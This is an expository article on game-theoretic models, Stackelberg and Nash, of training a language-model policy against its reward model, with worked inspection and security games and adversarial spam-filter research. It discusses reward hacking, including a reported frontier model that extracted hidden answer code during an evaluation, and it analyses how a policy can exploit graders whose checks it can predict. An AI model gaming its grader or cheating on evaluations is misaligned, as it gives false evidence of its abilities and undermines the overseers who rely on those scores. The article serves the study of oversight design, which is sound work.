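# Stackelberg and Nash formulations of the game between a policy and its reward model

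## The players, their payoffs and two meanings of "exploit"

Developers train large language models in stages. In one of the later stages, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, a second system scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can describe this arrangement as a game between the model and its scorer. Researchers have formulated this game in two main ways. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds. In a Nash game, both sides choose at the same time. The two forms can have different solutions, and the practical question is which of them, if either, prevents the model from getting high scores for bad responses.

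### The policy, the grader and true utility

The *policy* is the model being trained. For each prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. The *grader* scores the responses. Some graders are ordinary programs, such as a verifier that runs unit tests on code. Others are language models, either a *reward model*, which gives each response a number, or a *preference model*, which takes two responses and gives the probability that people would prefer the first. *True utility* is what the people training the policy want. Nobody can write it as a formula, so training uses a grader instead.

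Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe its usual two steps: developers learn a reward model from human feedback, then use it to train a policy. With language models the feedback is mostly comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into numbers by tying the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores:

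P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Equal scores give a response a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. Developers fit the reward model r by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calls this standard practice but warns that pooling several annotators into one scale is a kind of voting rule, and that the fitted ranking of two responses can depend on the other comparisons in the dataset. More important here, the data record annotators' choices, which are evidence about true utility but can be mistaken.

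Developers then train the policy to maximize

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and π₀ is the *reference policy*, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the responses the policy gives. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one piles probability onto responses that the old one rarely gave. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. (The policy that maximizes J has a closed form, which weights each reference probability by exp(r/β).)

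### What it means to solve a game

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's strategies. Player 1 plays s₁ and receives u₁(s₁, s₂), and player 2 plays s₂ and receives u₂(s₁, s₂). If the game has a leader, it is player 1.

| Term | In plain words | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | A strategy that no alternative beats, given what the other player does | s₂ ∈ BR₂(s₁) if u₂(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₂(s₁, t) for every t |
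| Nash equilibrium | Each strategy is a best response to the other | s₁ ∈ BR₁(s₂) and s₂ ∈ BR₂(s₁) |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | The leader makes the commitment that pays it most once the follower has responded | s₁ maximizes u₁(s₁, b(s₁)), with b(s₁) ∈ BR₂(s₁) |
| Zero-sum game | One player's gain is exactly the other's loss | u₁ + u₂ = 0 for all strategies |
| General-sum game | Interests may be partly opposed and partly shared | No restriction on u₁ + u₂ |
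| Deviation gain | The most a player could gain by changing strategy alone | δ₁ = max over t of u₁(t, s₂) − u₁(s₁, s₂) |

At a Nash equilibrium every player's deviation gain is zero. At a Stackelberg equilibrium the leader's need not be. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) spells out the reason: a leader weighing a different commitment has to reckon with a fresh response from the follower, whereas deviation gain holds the other player still. (When several responses suit the follower equally well, that paper adopts the convention that it picks the one best for the leader.)

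An outcome can have zero deviation gain and still be bad, even for the players. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Garrido-Merchán uses, two cooperating players earn 3 each and a lone defector earns 5, so the deviation gain at mutual cooperation is 2. The deviation gain is zero at mutual defection, where both players earn 1.

### Unbeatable in the game, useless outside it

Game theorists also call deviation gain "exploitability", which causes confusion in this subject. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for reinforcement learning in games, adds up all players' deviation gains and, in two-player constant-sum games, reports half the total as the exploitability of the pair. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that the term traditionally applies only to two-player zero-sum games. In such a game,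 a strategy is unexploitable if it guarantees the best worst-case result.

AI safety researchers instead say that a policy exploits its reward model when it raises that model's score while lowering true utility. They also call this reward hacking. Deviation gain depends only on the payoffs in the game, whereas reward exploitation compares the score with true utility, which may not appear in any player's payoff.

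In this example, a prompt has two possible responses. Response A is correct and plainly written, with a true utility of 1. Response B is wrong but fluent, with a true utility of 0, and annotators who cannot check the substance prefer it 75% of the time. The reward model is a Bradley-Terry model whose payoff is its fit to those choices. Its best response is to score B above A by ln 3, about 1.10, the gap at which the model predicts that 75% preference. We set A's score to 0, use the score as the policy's payoff, and leave out the KL penalty for now.

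| Policy | Grader's score | Policy's deviation gain | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 1.10 | 1 |
| A and B equally often (reference) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a Nash equilibrium because the policy already has the highest possible score and the reward model already fits its data as well as it can. It is also the Stackelberg outcome whichever player leads, since the reward model's fit to a fixed set of comparisons does not depend on the policy. Yet true utility is at its minimum. In the first row, the policy is the best possible one for the people training it, but it has the largest deviation gain in the table. A KL penalty reduces the loss of true utility but does not eliminate it. With β = 1, the best policy gives B three times in four, and true utility falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

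Garrido-Merchán treats the designer who selects the reward model as a leader and describes reward hacking as "the follower doing its job on a misspecified commitment", so on this view the policy is not malfunctioning when it hacks the reward.

Frontier models game their scorers. METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR also estimated how long a task, measured in hours of human work, the model can complete half the time. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, but METR considers neither figure robust.

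### Almost every imperfect grader is hackable

The two-response example uses a grader that has the order exactly backwards, and one might hope that a merely imperfect grader would be safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when that hope is justified. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected value of a policy under two reward functions, one the proxy and the other the true reward. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains π and π′ with

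J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

That is, moving from π to π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, but only if the robot's behavior is deterministic. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise stays idle averages one half on both. The proxy therefore ranks the second robot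 higher, even though its true reward is lower.

Language models also choose their responses at random, and the general result for such policies is discouraging. Call a reward *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value, and two rewards *equivalent* if they put all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policy set contains an open set (roughly, some policy together with every slight variation on it), then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable are equivalent. A proxy for a non-trivial true reward is therefore unhackable only if it is trivial or ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

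The argument is short when a policy chooses whole responses. Suppose neither reward is trivial and the pair is unhackable. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. Consider a mixture that plays the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's value under each reward increases steadily from the minimum to the maximum, so any policy π has the same value as the mixture at some λ = a under the first reward and at some λ = b under the second. If a and b differed, the mixture with λ halfway between them would have a higher value than π under one reward and a lower value under the other, which would make the pair hackable. So a equals b for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

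*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem with an argument closer to how training works. At each policy, it compares the directions in which the two values increase. If any direction raises one value and lowers the other, a small step along it produces a hackable pair. The two rewards must be equivalent if no policy has such a direction.

Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help either, because Skalse and colleagues show that both sets contain open sets. The set of all policies within some fixed KL divergence of a reference policy also contains an open set if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability.

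For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues stated that a non-trivial, non-equivalent, unhackable proxy always exists as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that the policies' visit counts, which for single responses are just the response probabilities, must also not all lie on one line. On a line, policies differ only in their position along it, so a second reward can only keep their order, reverse it or make them all tie. With only two possible responses to a prompt, the response probabilities always lie on a line, which is why the grader in the example had to be right, indifferent or backwards.

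The theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models. There are vastly more possible responses than a network has weights, so the set of policies the network can represent has too few dimensions to contain an open set, and Skalse and colleagues only partly resolve the case of infinite sets like this. They also call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of reward functions as hackable if the proxy undervalues excellent behavior, even if training would never find that behavior. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

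Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan define hacking more narrowly in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). The proxy must correlate with true reward on the behavior of a base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. This excludes the backwards grader above, but the definition is still easy to satisfy. Suppose A and B again have true utilities of 1 and 0, and a new grader scores both correctly but gives a score of 2 to a third response, C, whose true utility is 0. If the base policy gives C once in a hundred times and splits the rest evenly between A and B, score and true utility have a correlation of 0.92. The policy with the highest score still gives C every time, and true utility drops from about 0.5 to 0.

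A solution of a game is a particular policy, so the most important question is whether the reversal occurs at the policy that optimization reaches. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in its definition of hacking, which requires every policy that is optimal for the proxy to do worse on true reward than some alternative with a lower proxy score. The paper also demonstrates hacking in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. After training on the sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward, the model answered in eight tokens that the remainder of 46⁹²⁵ divided by 21 is 1, when it is 4.

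### Four choices that define the game

The outcome of optimization depends on how the game between a policy and its grader is defined, and defining that game requires four decisions.

- Who the players are. A frozen reward model makes no moves, which leaves the policy as the only player and reduces Nash equilibrium to ordinary maximization of J. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) makes the provider of the reward model a player. In preference games both players are policies, and a preference model decides between their responses.
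- What each player is paid. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) sets up a zero-sum game, in which the follower gains whatever the leader loses. The provider in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* has a reward model of the user's preferences, possibly learned from the user's past data, so even there an estimate stands in for true utility.
- Who moves first, if anyone does. The provider in that game leads: it may hand over a different reward model from the one it believes, in anticipation of what optimization will do with it.
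- How fully each player responds. Garrido-Merchán observes that adversarial training is a Stackelberg game if the inner adversary trains to convergence before each outer update, and a simultaneous-move game if both update at the same rate. A KL penalty also limits the response, and *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* imposes such a pull toward a reference policy on both players.

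## When moving first matters: the theory of commitment, 1928 to 2011

A grader that commits to a checking routine can get different behavior from a policy than a grader that picks its checks as it goes. A small inspection game shows how large the difference can be. The grader chooses between a quick check and a strict one. The policy either works honestly or exploits by writing a bad response designed to pass the quick check. Each cell below lists the grader's payoff first.

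| | Policy works honestly | Policy exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Grader checks cheaply | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Grader checks strictly | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |

The policy receives a payoff of 2 for honest work under either check. For an exploit, it receives 3 if the exploit gets through and 0 if the strict check catches it. The grader's payoff is true utility minus a penalty for checking, so its objective matches that of the people training the policy, unlike the objective of the reward model fitted to annotators' mistakes.

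### Three solutions of one game

No pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium. If the grader always checks cheaply, the policy exploits. The grader then prefers strict checks, which make honest work the policy's better choice, and once the policy is honest the grader prefers cheap checks again. In equilibrium, therefore, both players must randomize, which game theorists call playing a *mixed strategy* (a fixed choice is a *pure* one). Let p be the probability of a strict check and q the probability that the policy exploits. The grader will randomize only if both checks pay it the same, and the policy only if honesty and exploitation do:

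4(1 − q) = 3(1 − q) + q, so q = 1/2

2 = 3(1 − p), so p = 1/3

The policy exploits half the time, the grader is strict a third of the time, and each earns 2.

When the grader leads, it commits to a probability p of strict checks, and the policy responds to that value. If p is at least 1/3, honesty is a best response and the grader earns 4(1 − p) + 3p = 4 − p, which is highest at p = 1/3. If p is lower, the policy exploits and the grader earns only p. So the grader commits to strict checks a third of the time, the policy stays honest, and the grader earns 11/3, or about 3.67.

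If the policy leads, it commits to exploiting with probability q. When q is at most 1/2, the grader checks lightly and the policy earns 2(1 − q) + 3q = 2 + q. When q is above 1/2, the grader checks strictly and the policy earns 2(1 − q), which is less than 1. The policy therefore does best by committing to q = 1/2, where it earns 2.5 and the grader earns 2.

| Solution | Strict checks | Exploits | Grader earns | Policy earns | Leader's deviation gain |
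|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | no leader; 0 for both |
| Grader leads | 1/3 | 0 | 11/3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Policy leads | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 5/2 | 1/2 |

The grader checks at the same rate in the first two rows, so its whole gain from leading comes from the policy's response, which changes from exploiting half the time to never exploiting. That response isn't part of a Nash equilibrium, because a grader facing a policy that never exploits would gain 1/3 by dropping the strict checks.

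### Why order drops out of zero-sum games

Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, trace the idea of a leader back to the beginnings of game theory. In the 1920s Émile Borel and John von Neumann both asked what a player could secure against the worst an opponent might do. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later made that question precise by describing two auxiliary games. In one, the first player chooses a mixed strategy, and the second player knows its probabilities, but not the result of the draw, before choosing. The other reverses the order.

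Let u(x, y) be what player 1 receives in a zero-sum game when the players use mixed strategies x and y. If player 1 moves first, it can secure the maximum over x of the minimum over y. If player 2 moves first, it can hold player 1 to the minimum over y of the maximum over x. Moving second never hurts, so the first quantity cannot exceed the second. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that, when each player has finitely many pure strategies and may mix them, the two are equal:

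max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

Game theorists call this common number the *value* of the game.

In a two-player zero-sum game with a Nash equilibrium (x\*, y\*), player 1's payoff u under optimal play is the same whoever moves first. Since y\* is player 2's best response to x\*, player 1 can move first with x\* and be sure of at least u(x\*, y\*). Since x\* is player 1's best response to y\*, player 2 can move first with y\* and concede no more than u(x\*, y\*). Player 1 therefore gets at least u(x\*, y\*) by moving first and at most u(x\*, y\*) by moving second. Moving second is never worse for player 1, so the two payoffs are equal. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that the best strategies to commit to in such games are exactly the Nash strategies. Stackelberg and Nash solutions generalize the same idea in different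 ways to games that are not zero-sum.

The inspection game is not zero-sum, because under a strict check both players prefer honest work to exploitation. A grader that moves first uses this shared interest.

The theorem also depends on both players being able to randomize. Suppose a grader has time to audit either the argument of a response or its citations, and a policy hides one error in one of the two. The grader gets 1 if it finds the error and 0 if it doesn't, and the policy gets the opposite. If neither side can randomize, whoever moves first loses, because the policy can hide its error in the part it knows the grader won't audit, and the grader can find an error if it knows where the policy put it. If both can randomize, the first mover picks each part half the time, and the grader finds half the errors whichever side moves first. A reward model that always gives the same response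 the same score cannot randomize in this way, but a pipeline that draws its grader at random can.

The minimax theorem extends to continuous strategies, such as the weights of a neural network, when the payoff is concave in the maximizing player's strategy and convex in the minimizing player's, and both players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. Concave means that a strategy halfway between two others has a payoff at least as high as the average of theirs. Suppose one player chooses x between 0 and 1 to maximize (x − y)², and the other chooses y between 0 and 1 to minimize it. If the maximizer moves first, the minimizer copies the number and the payoff is 0. If the minimizer moves first, it picks 1/2, the maximizer picks 0 or 1, and the payoff is 1/4. Order matters here, even though the game is zero-sum, because the payoff is convex in x rather than concave.

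Neural networks are in the same position. A reward model's average score is linear in the policy's response probabilities, but training changes the players' weights and does not set those probabilities directly. Averaging the weights of two networks does not generally produce a network that behaves like an even mixture of the two. Researchers on generative adversarial networks later turned to points that are minimax only locally. Keeping several networks and drawing one at random would restore mixing. In the number game, a maximizer that draws 0 or 1 with equal probability secures 1/4 even when it moves first.

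### The advantage belongs to whoever leads

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proved that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy has an advantage in general-sum games. The leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends a move to each player and neither wants to disobey. The main step for Nash equilibria is that the leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played in a Nash equilibrium. If the follower chooses a best response and settles ties in the leader's favor, the leader gets at least its Nash payoff, and a different commitment may give it more.

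The gain from commitment usually comes from mixing. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that, except in degenerate games (those with an unusual number of ties), if the leader's best commitment, pure or mixed, is a pure strategy, it forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's response. So if the best commitment earns the leader more than every Nash equilibrium, it must be mixed. In the inspection game, a grader that can commit only to pure strategies would always check strictly and earn 3, which is more than the Nash payoff of 2 but less than the 11/3 it could earn by mixing.

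The theorem makes no promise to the follower. In the inspection game the follower earns 2 whichever side leads, exactly its Nash payoff. Conitzer's main example is harsher. The leader chooses up or down and the follower left or right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader always does better by playing up, so the follower plays left and both earn 1. A leader who commits to down gets the follower to play right and earns 2. If the leader instead commits to playing down slightly more than half the time, the follower still plays right and the leader earns almost 2.5, while the follower's payoff drops to about one half.

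Commitment can also help both sides. Leonardos and Melolidakis study the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two travelers claim compensation for identical lost luggage and the lower claimant receives a small bonus at the other's expense. In the only Nash equilibrium, both make the lowest possible claim. If one traveler commits first, both earn the same payoff, and the outcome is close to the best they could reach together and to what people do in experiments.

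In learning systems, too, the outcome depends on who leads. Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, used reinforcement learning to train agents to trade ammunition in a task based on the video game *Space Invaders*. Prices and payoffs moved in favor of whichever agent led, buyer or seller. A proposal to control a policy by having its grader lead therefore needs to show that the grader does lead. In RLHF, either the policy or the reward model can lead, depending on how developers update them.

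Leading benefits a grader only in terms of its own payoff. In the earlier example of the fluent wrong answer, leading did not increase true utility. Commitment helps the people doing the training when the leader's payoff tracks what they want.

### When honest and exploiting responses score the same

The grader's best commitment is to check strictly a third of the time. This leaves the policy indifferent between honest work, which has a payoff of 2, and exploitation, which has an expected payoff of 3 × 2/3 = 2. The grader gets 11/3 if the policy works honestly at this tie, but only 1/3 if it exploits. In a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, while in a *weak* one it breaks them against the leader.

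Under the pessimistic rule, the inspection game has no solution when the grader leads. Any rate of strict checks above 1/3 keeps the policy honest, and the grader's payoff rises as the rate falls toward 1/3, then collapses at 1/3 itself. There is no lowest rate above 1/3, so there is no best commitment. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) gives this possible nonexistence as the main reason researchers adopted the strong version. They usually defend its optimism by arguing that a leader can give up a tiny amount to break the tie. Here, if the grader checks strictly 34% of the time, the policy gets 2 from honesty and 1.98 from exploitation, and the grader still earns 3.66.

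Ties arise regularly because an optimizing leader deters the follower no more than it must, which leaves the follower indifferent. Guo and colleagues call ties in security games "a fundamentally recurring situation."

A policy trained with a KL penalty doesn't follow either tie-breaking rule. Under the exp(r/β) weighting, two responses with equal average scores keep the odds they had before training. If the reference policy exploits half the time, the trained policy still does so at the tie, and the grader's payoff is 2, as in the Nash equilibrium. A larger margin reduces exploitation. If the grader checks strictly half the time, exploitation scores an average of 1.5, and with β = 0.25 the policy exploits about 12% of the time.

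The small adjustment can also be impossible. Guo and colleagues consider a defender who has one resource and four targets but can cover the targets only in certain combinations. The strong equilibrium gives the defender −1/3, assuming that an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender prefers. But every small change of strategy makes some other target more attractive to the attacker, and the best payoff the defender can induce near that strategy is −2/3. A quite different strategy guarantees a payoff arbitrarily close to −1/2. The commitment that looks best under friendly tie-breaking is therefore the wrong choice in this game, and Guo and colleagues propose ranking commitments by what the leader can actually induce.

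Guo and colleagues call two targets *identical* if the attacker's payoffs from them are equal whatever the defender does. The counterpart in training is an exploit that no available check can distinguish from honest work. Suppose the inspection game also includes a disguised exploit that gives the policy 2 and the grader 0 under both checks. The grader's payoff in the strong equilibrium is still 11/3, because that equilibrium assumes that the indifferent policy chooses honesty. But no checking rate makes honesty strictly better for the policy than the disguised exploit. The most the grader can guarantee is about 1/3, which it gets by using the strict check slightly less than a third of the time and letting the policy exploit openly. The grader cannot remove this kind of tie by commitment and needs a new check that scores the two responses differently.

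### Computing commitments, and the security games

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute an optimal commitment. For each pure strategy of the follower, their method finds the leader's best mixture among those that make that strategy a best response. It then picks the best of these mixtures for the leader. The inspection game needs two such calculations, one for honesty (11/3) and one for exploitation (1/3). Each calculation is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, so the total time grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table. Conitzer notes that no polynomial-time method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game. When the follower's payoffs are private information, however, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best commitment is NP-hard, which means an efficient method is very unlikely to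 exist.

The method's efficiency is mostly theoretical for language models. It solves one linear program for each pure strategy of the follower, and a policy that writes 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses to a single prompt.

Security agencies faced games of manageable size. Los Angeles International Airport used a system called ARMOR to randomize road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service used a related system, IRIS, to assign marshals to flights. Both use a model in which attackers study the defender's probabilities before choosing a target. If attackers can't observe those probabilities, the game is simultaneous, and the Stackelberg strategy might be a mistake. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, first published in 2011, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) asked when the defender can ignore the difference between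 the two games.

Their answer relies on two conditions. The attacker must strike only one target, and the defender must be free to cover any part of a planned patrol without the rest. Then every strong Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy. The Los Angeles airport game satisfies both conditions, but the air marshals' game doesn't satisfy the second because marshals have to fly complete tours.

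One of their counterexamples has four targets, which the defender can cover only in pairs. The defender strongly prefers an attack on target 1 to one on target 2, but the same patrol covers both. Always covering the pair makes target 2 more attractive to the attacker than target 1. A defender who can commit therefore covers the pair only half the time, the attacker chooses target 1, and the defender earns 9.5. In the simultaneous game, the defender cannot influence the attacker's choice by covering the pair less often, so it always covers the pair, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender earns −2.

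The equivalence can fail when the attacker can strike twice, even if patrols are flexible. In another of their examples, the defender loses 11 if target 1 is attacked while uncovered and 10 if it is attacked while covered. For each of two lesser targets, the losses are 3 and 0. A defender who commits first covers target 1 two-thirds of the time. The attacker sees this and strikes the other two targets instead, so the defender's expected loss is 5. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker doesn't respond to changes in coverage, so covering target 1 would not deter the attack there and would reduce the loss by only 1. The defender therefore leaves it uncovered, and the expected loss is 12.5.

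Korzhyk and colleagues also generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With a single attack, the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy in generally fewer than 6% of the games, even when patrols were inflexible. With two or three attacks, this happened in many of the games. Language models more closely resemble the games with multiple attacks, since a policy answers many prompts and can exploit several weaknesses of a grader at once.

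### What makes a grader's commitment credible

In Conitzer's account, the leader must be unable to go back on its commitment, and the follower must see that commitment before moving. Announcing a strategy meets neither condition. In his up-and-down game, a leader who merely says "down" still gains by playing up, and the follower knows it. The grader in the inspection game has the same incentive to deviate. Once the policy is honest, strict checks look like a waste of money, and developers who see no exploits in the logs have a reason to cut them. A credible pipeline fixes the rate of strict checks before training begins and keeps it unchanged even when no exploits turn up.

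The policy must not learn which check was drawn before it responds. Conitzer stresses that committing to a mixture differs from randomizing over which pure strategy to commit to, because in the second case the follower sees the result of the draw. If the policy can tell from the prompt which check is coming, it will work honestly under strict checks and exploit the grader under the others. With strict checks one third of the time, the grader's payoff then falls from 11/3 to 1, which is lower than in the Nash equilibrium. The pipeline should therefore choose the check after the policy responds, and prompts headed for strict checks should look like all the others.

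But the policy must be able to learn the rate. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment (2016)* covers followers who cannot tell some of the leader's actions apart. If they cannot tell any of them apart, the outcomes in which the leader can't gain from an undetected deviation are exactly the Nash equilibria. If a strict check's findings go into a report but never into the reward, the policy cannot tell whether the check was run, so the check gives the grader no power to lead.

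Korzhyk and colleagues model the cases in between by letting the follower observe the commitment with some probability. The inspection game is a favorable case for this model because checking strictly a third of the time is part of an equilibrium at every such probability. If ties are broken in the grader's favor, the grader's payoff rises linearly with that probability, from 2 when the policy never observes the rate of strict checks to 11/3 when it always does.

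A policy in training can learn the rate of strict checks only from its scores, which are noisy enough to hide small differences. With strict checks 34% of the time, an exploit scores either 3 or 0 and averages 1.98, which is 0.02 less than honest work. The policy would have to try about 5,000 exploits before the standard error of that average shrank to 0.02. With strict checks half the time, the gap is wider and nine attempts are enough. The higher rate lowers the grader's payoff against an honest policy from 3.66 to 3.5, a small loss for making the gap detectable in training.

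Retraining the grader can also undermine its commitment. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that a learning update based only on the leader's results in play, ignoring how followers will change their response, can move the leader towards a lower payoff. This might happen in the inspection game, where each cut in the rate of strict checks raises the grader's payoff against an honest policy until the rate drops below a third and the policy starts exploiting. Gerstgrasser and colleagues propose judging each candidate commitment by its results after the followers have adapted to it. For a grader, that would mean training a policy against every checking rate under consideration, or training one model to predict how policies would respond.

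## Classifiers whose subjects adapt to them, 2004 to 2021

Spammers rewrite emails to get past filters, and loan applicants change their behavior to raise their credit scores. Both adapt to an automated grader, as a policy adapts to its reward model in training. From 2004 on, researchers modeled such cases as games between a classifier and the people whose emails or applications it classifies. They also compared Nash and Stackelberg solutions on real email.

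### Spam filters and spammers

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues gave the spam filter and the spammer explicit payoffs. The filter earns 1 for each email it classifies correctly. It loses 1 for each spam email it lets through and, depending on the experiment, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate email it blocks. The spammer earns 20 for each spam email that gets through. In the simplest scenario, the spammer loses 1 for each word added as a disguise, so adding more than 20 words is never worthwhile.

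Dalvi and colleagues considered the Nash equilibrium but set it aside because a spammer's strategy has to specify a disguise for every possible email, which leaves far too many strategies to search. They also thought it highly unrealistic to assume that the opponent would play optimally. So they studied one move by each side. The filter starts as naive Bayes, a standard method that adds up the evidence from each word, and is trained on undisguised email. The spammer then finds the disguise that takes the least effort to get each email past this filter. Finally, the filter adapts by working out, for each incoming email, which spam emails the spammer would have turned into exactly this one, and counting their probability toward a verdict of spam.

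One test used 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails, with a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate one. The original filter missed 94 spam emails before the spammer added words and all 481 afterwards. The adapted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate emails. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the original filter missed 408 spam emails and the adapted filter missed 164.

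The adapted filter has the advantage of moving last, against a spammer who expects the old filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue, it never reached an equilibrium. Spammers added the words most typical of legitimate mail, and the retrained filter stopped treating those words as evidence of legitimacy. The spammers then switched to other words, after which the first ones became useful again. The filter's payoff alternated between two values.

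### Nash and Stackelberg filters on the same email

Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, returned to the simultaneous game and looked for conditions that give it a single equilibrium. They later treated all senders, honest and abusive, as one player. Let xᵢ be an email in the training data, yᵢ its label (+1 for spam, −1 for legitimate) and ẋᵢ the version the senders turn it into. The filter chooses weights w and gives each email the spam score w·ẋᵢ. In the version based on logistic regression, with all n emails weighted equally, the costs are

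filter: (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·ẋᵢ)) + (ρ_F/2) ‖w‖²

senders: (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(w·ẋᵢ)) + (ρ_S/2n) Σ ‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The filter's loss increases with classification errors and with the size of its weights. The senders' loss increases with their emails' spam scores, whatever the true label, and with how much they alter the emails. High scores for spam reduce the filter's loss and increase the senders', but low scores for legitimate email reduce both, so the game is not zero-sum.

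A game with several equilibria is dangerous for both sides, because a filter from one equilibrium can do arbitrarily badly against senders playing another. The 2009 paper's proof of uniqueness contained an error. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) replaced the theorem. An equilibrium exists if the cost functions are smooth and convex and both players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. It is unique if the two loss functions also have the same curvature and the penalties are strong enough. For the cost functions above, ρ_F · ρ_S ≥ 1 is sufficient. The weaker the penalty on senders for altering email, the more strongly the filter must penalize its own weights. In experiments, two different algorithms still found the same equilibrium when the product was a quarter of this bound. At an eighth or a sixteenth of the bound,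 some runs failed to converge or moved towards different equilibria.

In a simultaneous game, senders know nothing about the filter when they write, but real spammers can probe it with test messages. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, therefore let the filter commit first and the senders respond to it. The senders' best response shifts each email in the direction that lowers its score fastest. If their loss is the score itself, every score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ_S. Training the filter in the simultaneous game treats this shift as fixed, whereas training a filter that moves first accounts for larger weights causing a larger shift.

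Brückner and Scheffer trained both kinds of filter on 400 old emails at a time and tested them on later emails from four collections, each divided into 20 successive periods. The table shows in how many of the 80 periods one filter did significantly better or worse than another.

| Filter | Wins–losses against ordinary logistic regression | Wins–losses against Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 72–0 | |
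| Stackelberg, senders with logistic loss | 57–5 | 16–14 |
| Stackelberg, senders with linear loss | 48–6 | 17–33 |
| Stackelberg, senders who want to maximize the filter's loss | 29–0 | 2–57 |

Modeling the senders greatly improved the filters, but the order of moves made little difference. When the senders had the same logistic loss in both games, the two solutions performed almost equally well, with no significant difference in 50 of the 80 periods. Assumptions about what the senders wanted mattered more, and the filter based on the pessimistic assumption of a pure opponent did worst of the game-based filters. However, the emails came from real people who followed none of the models, so the comparison can't show which solution is better when senders actually move second.

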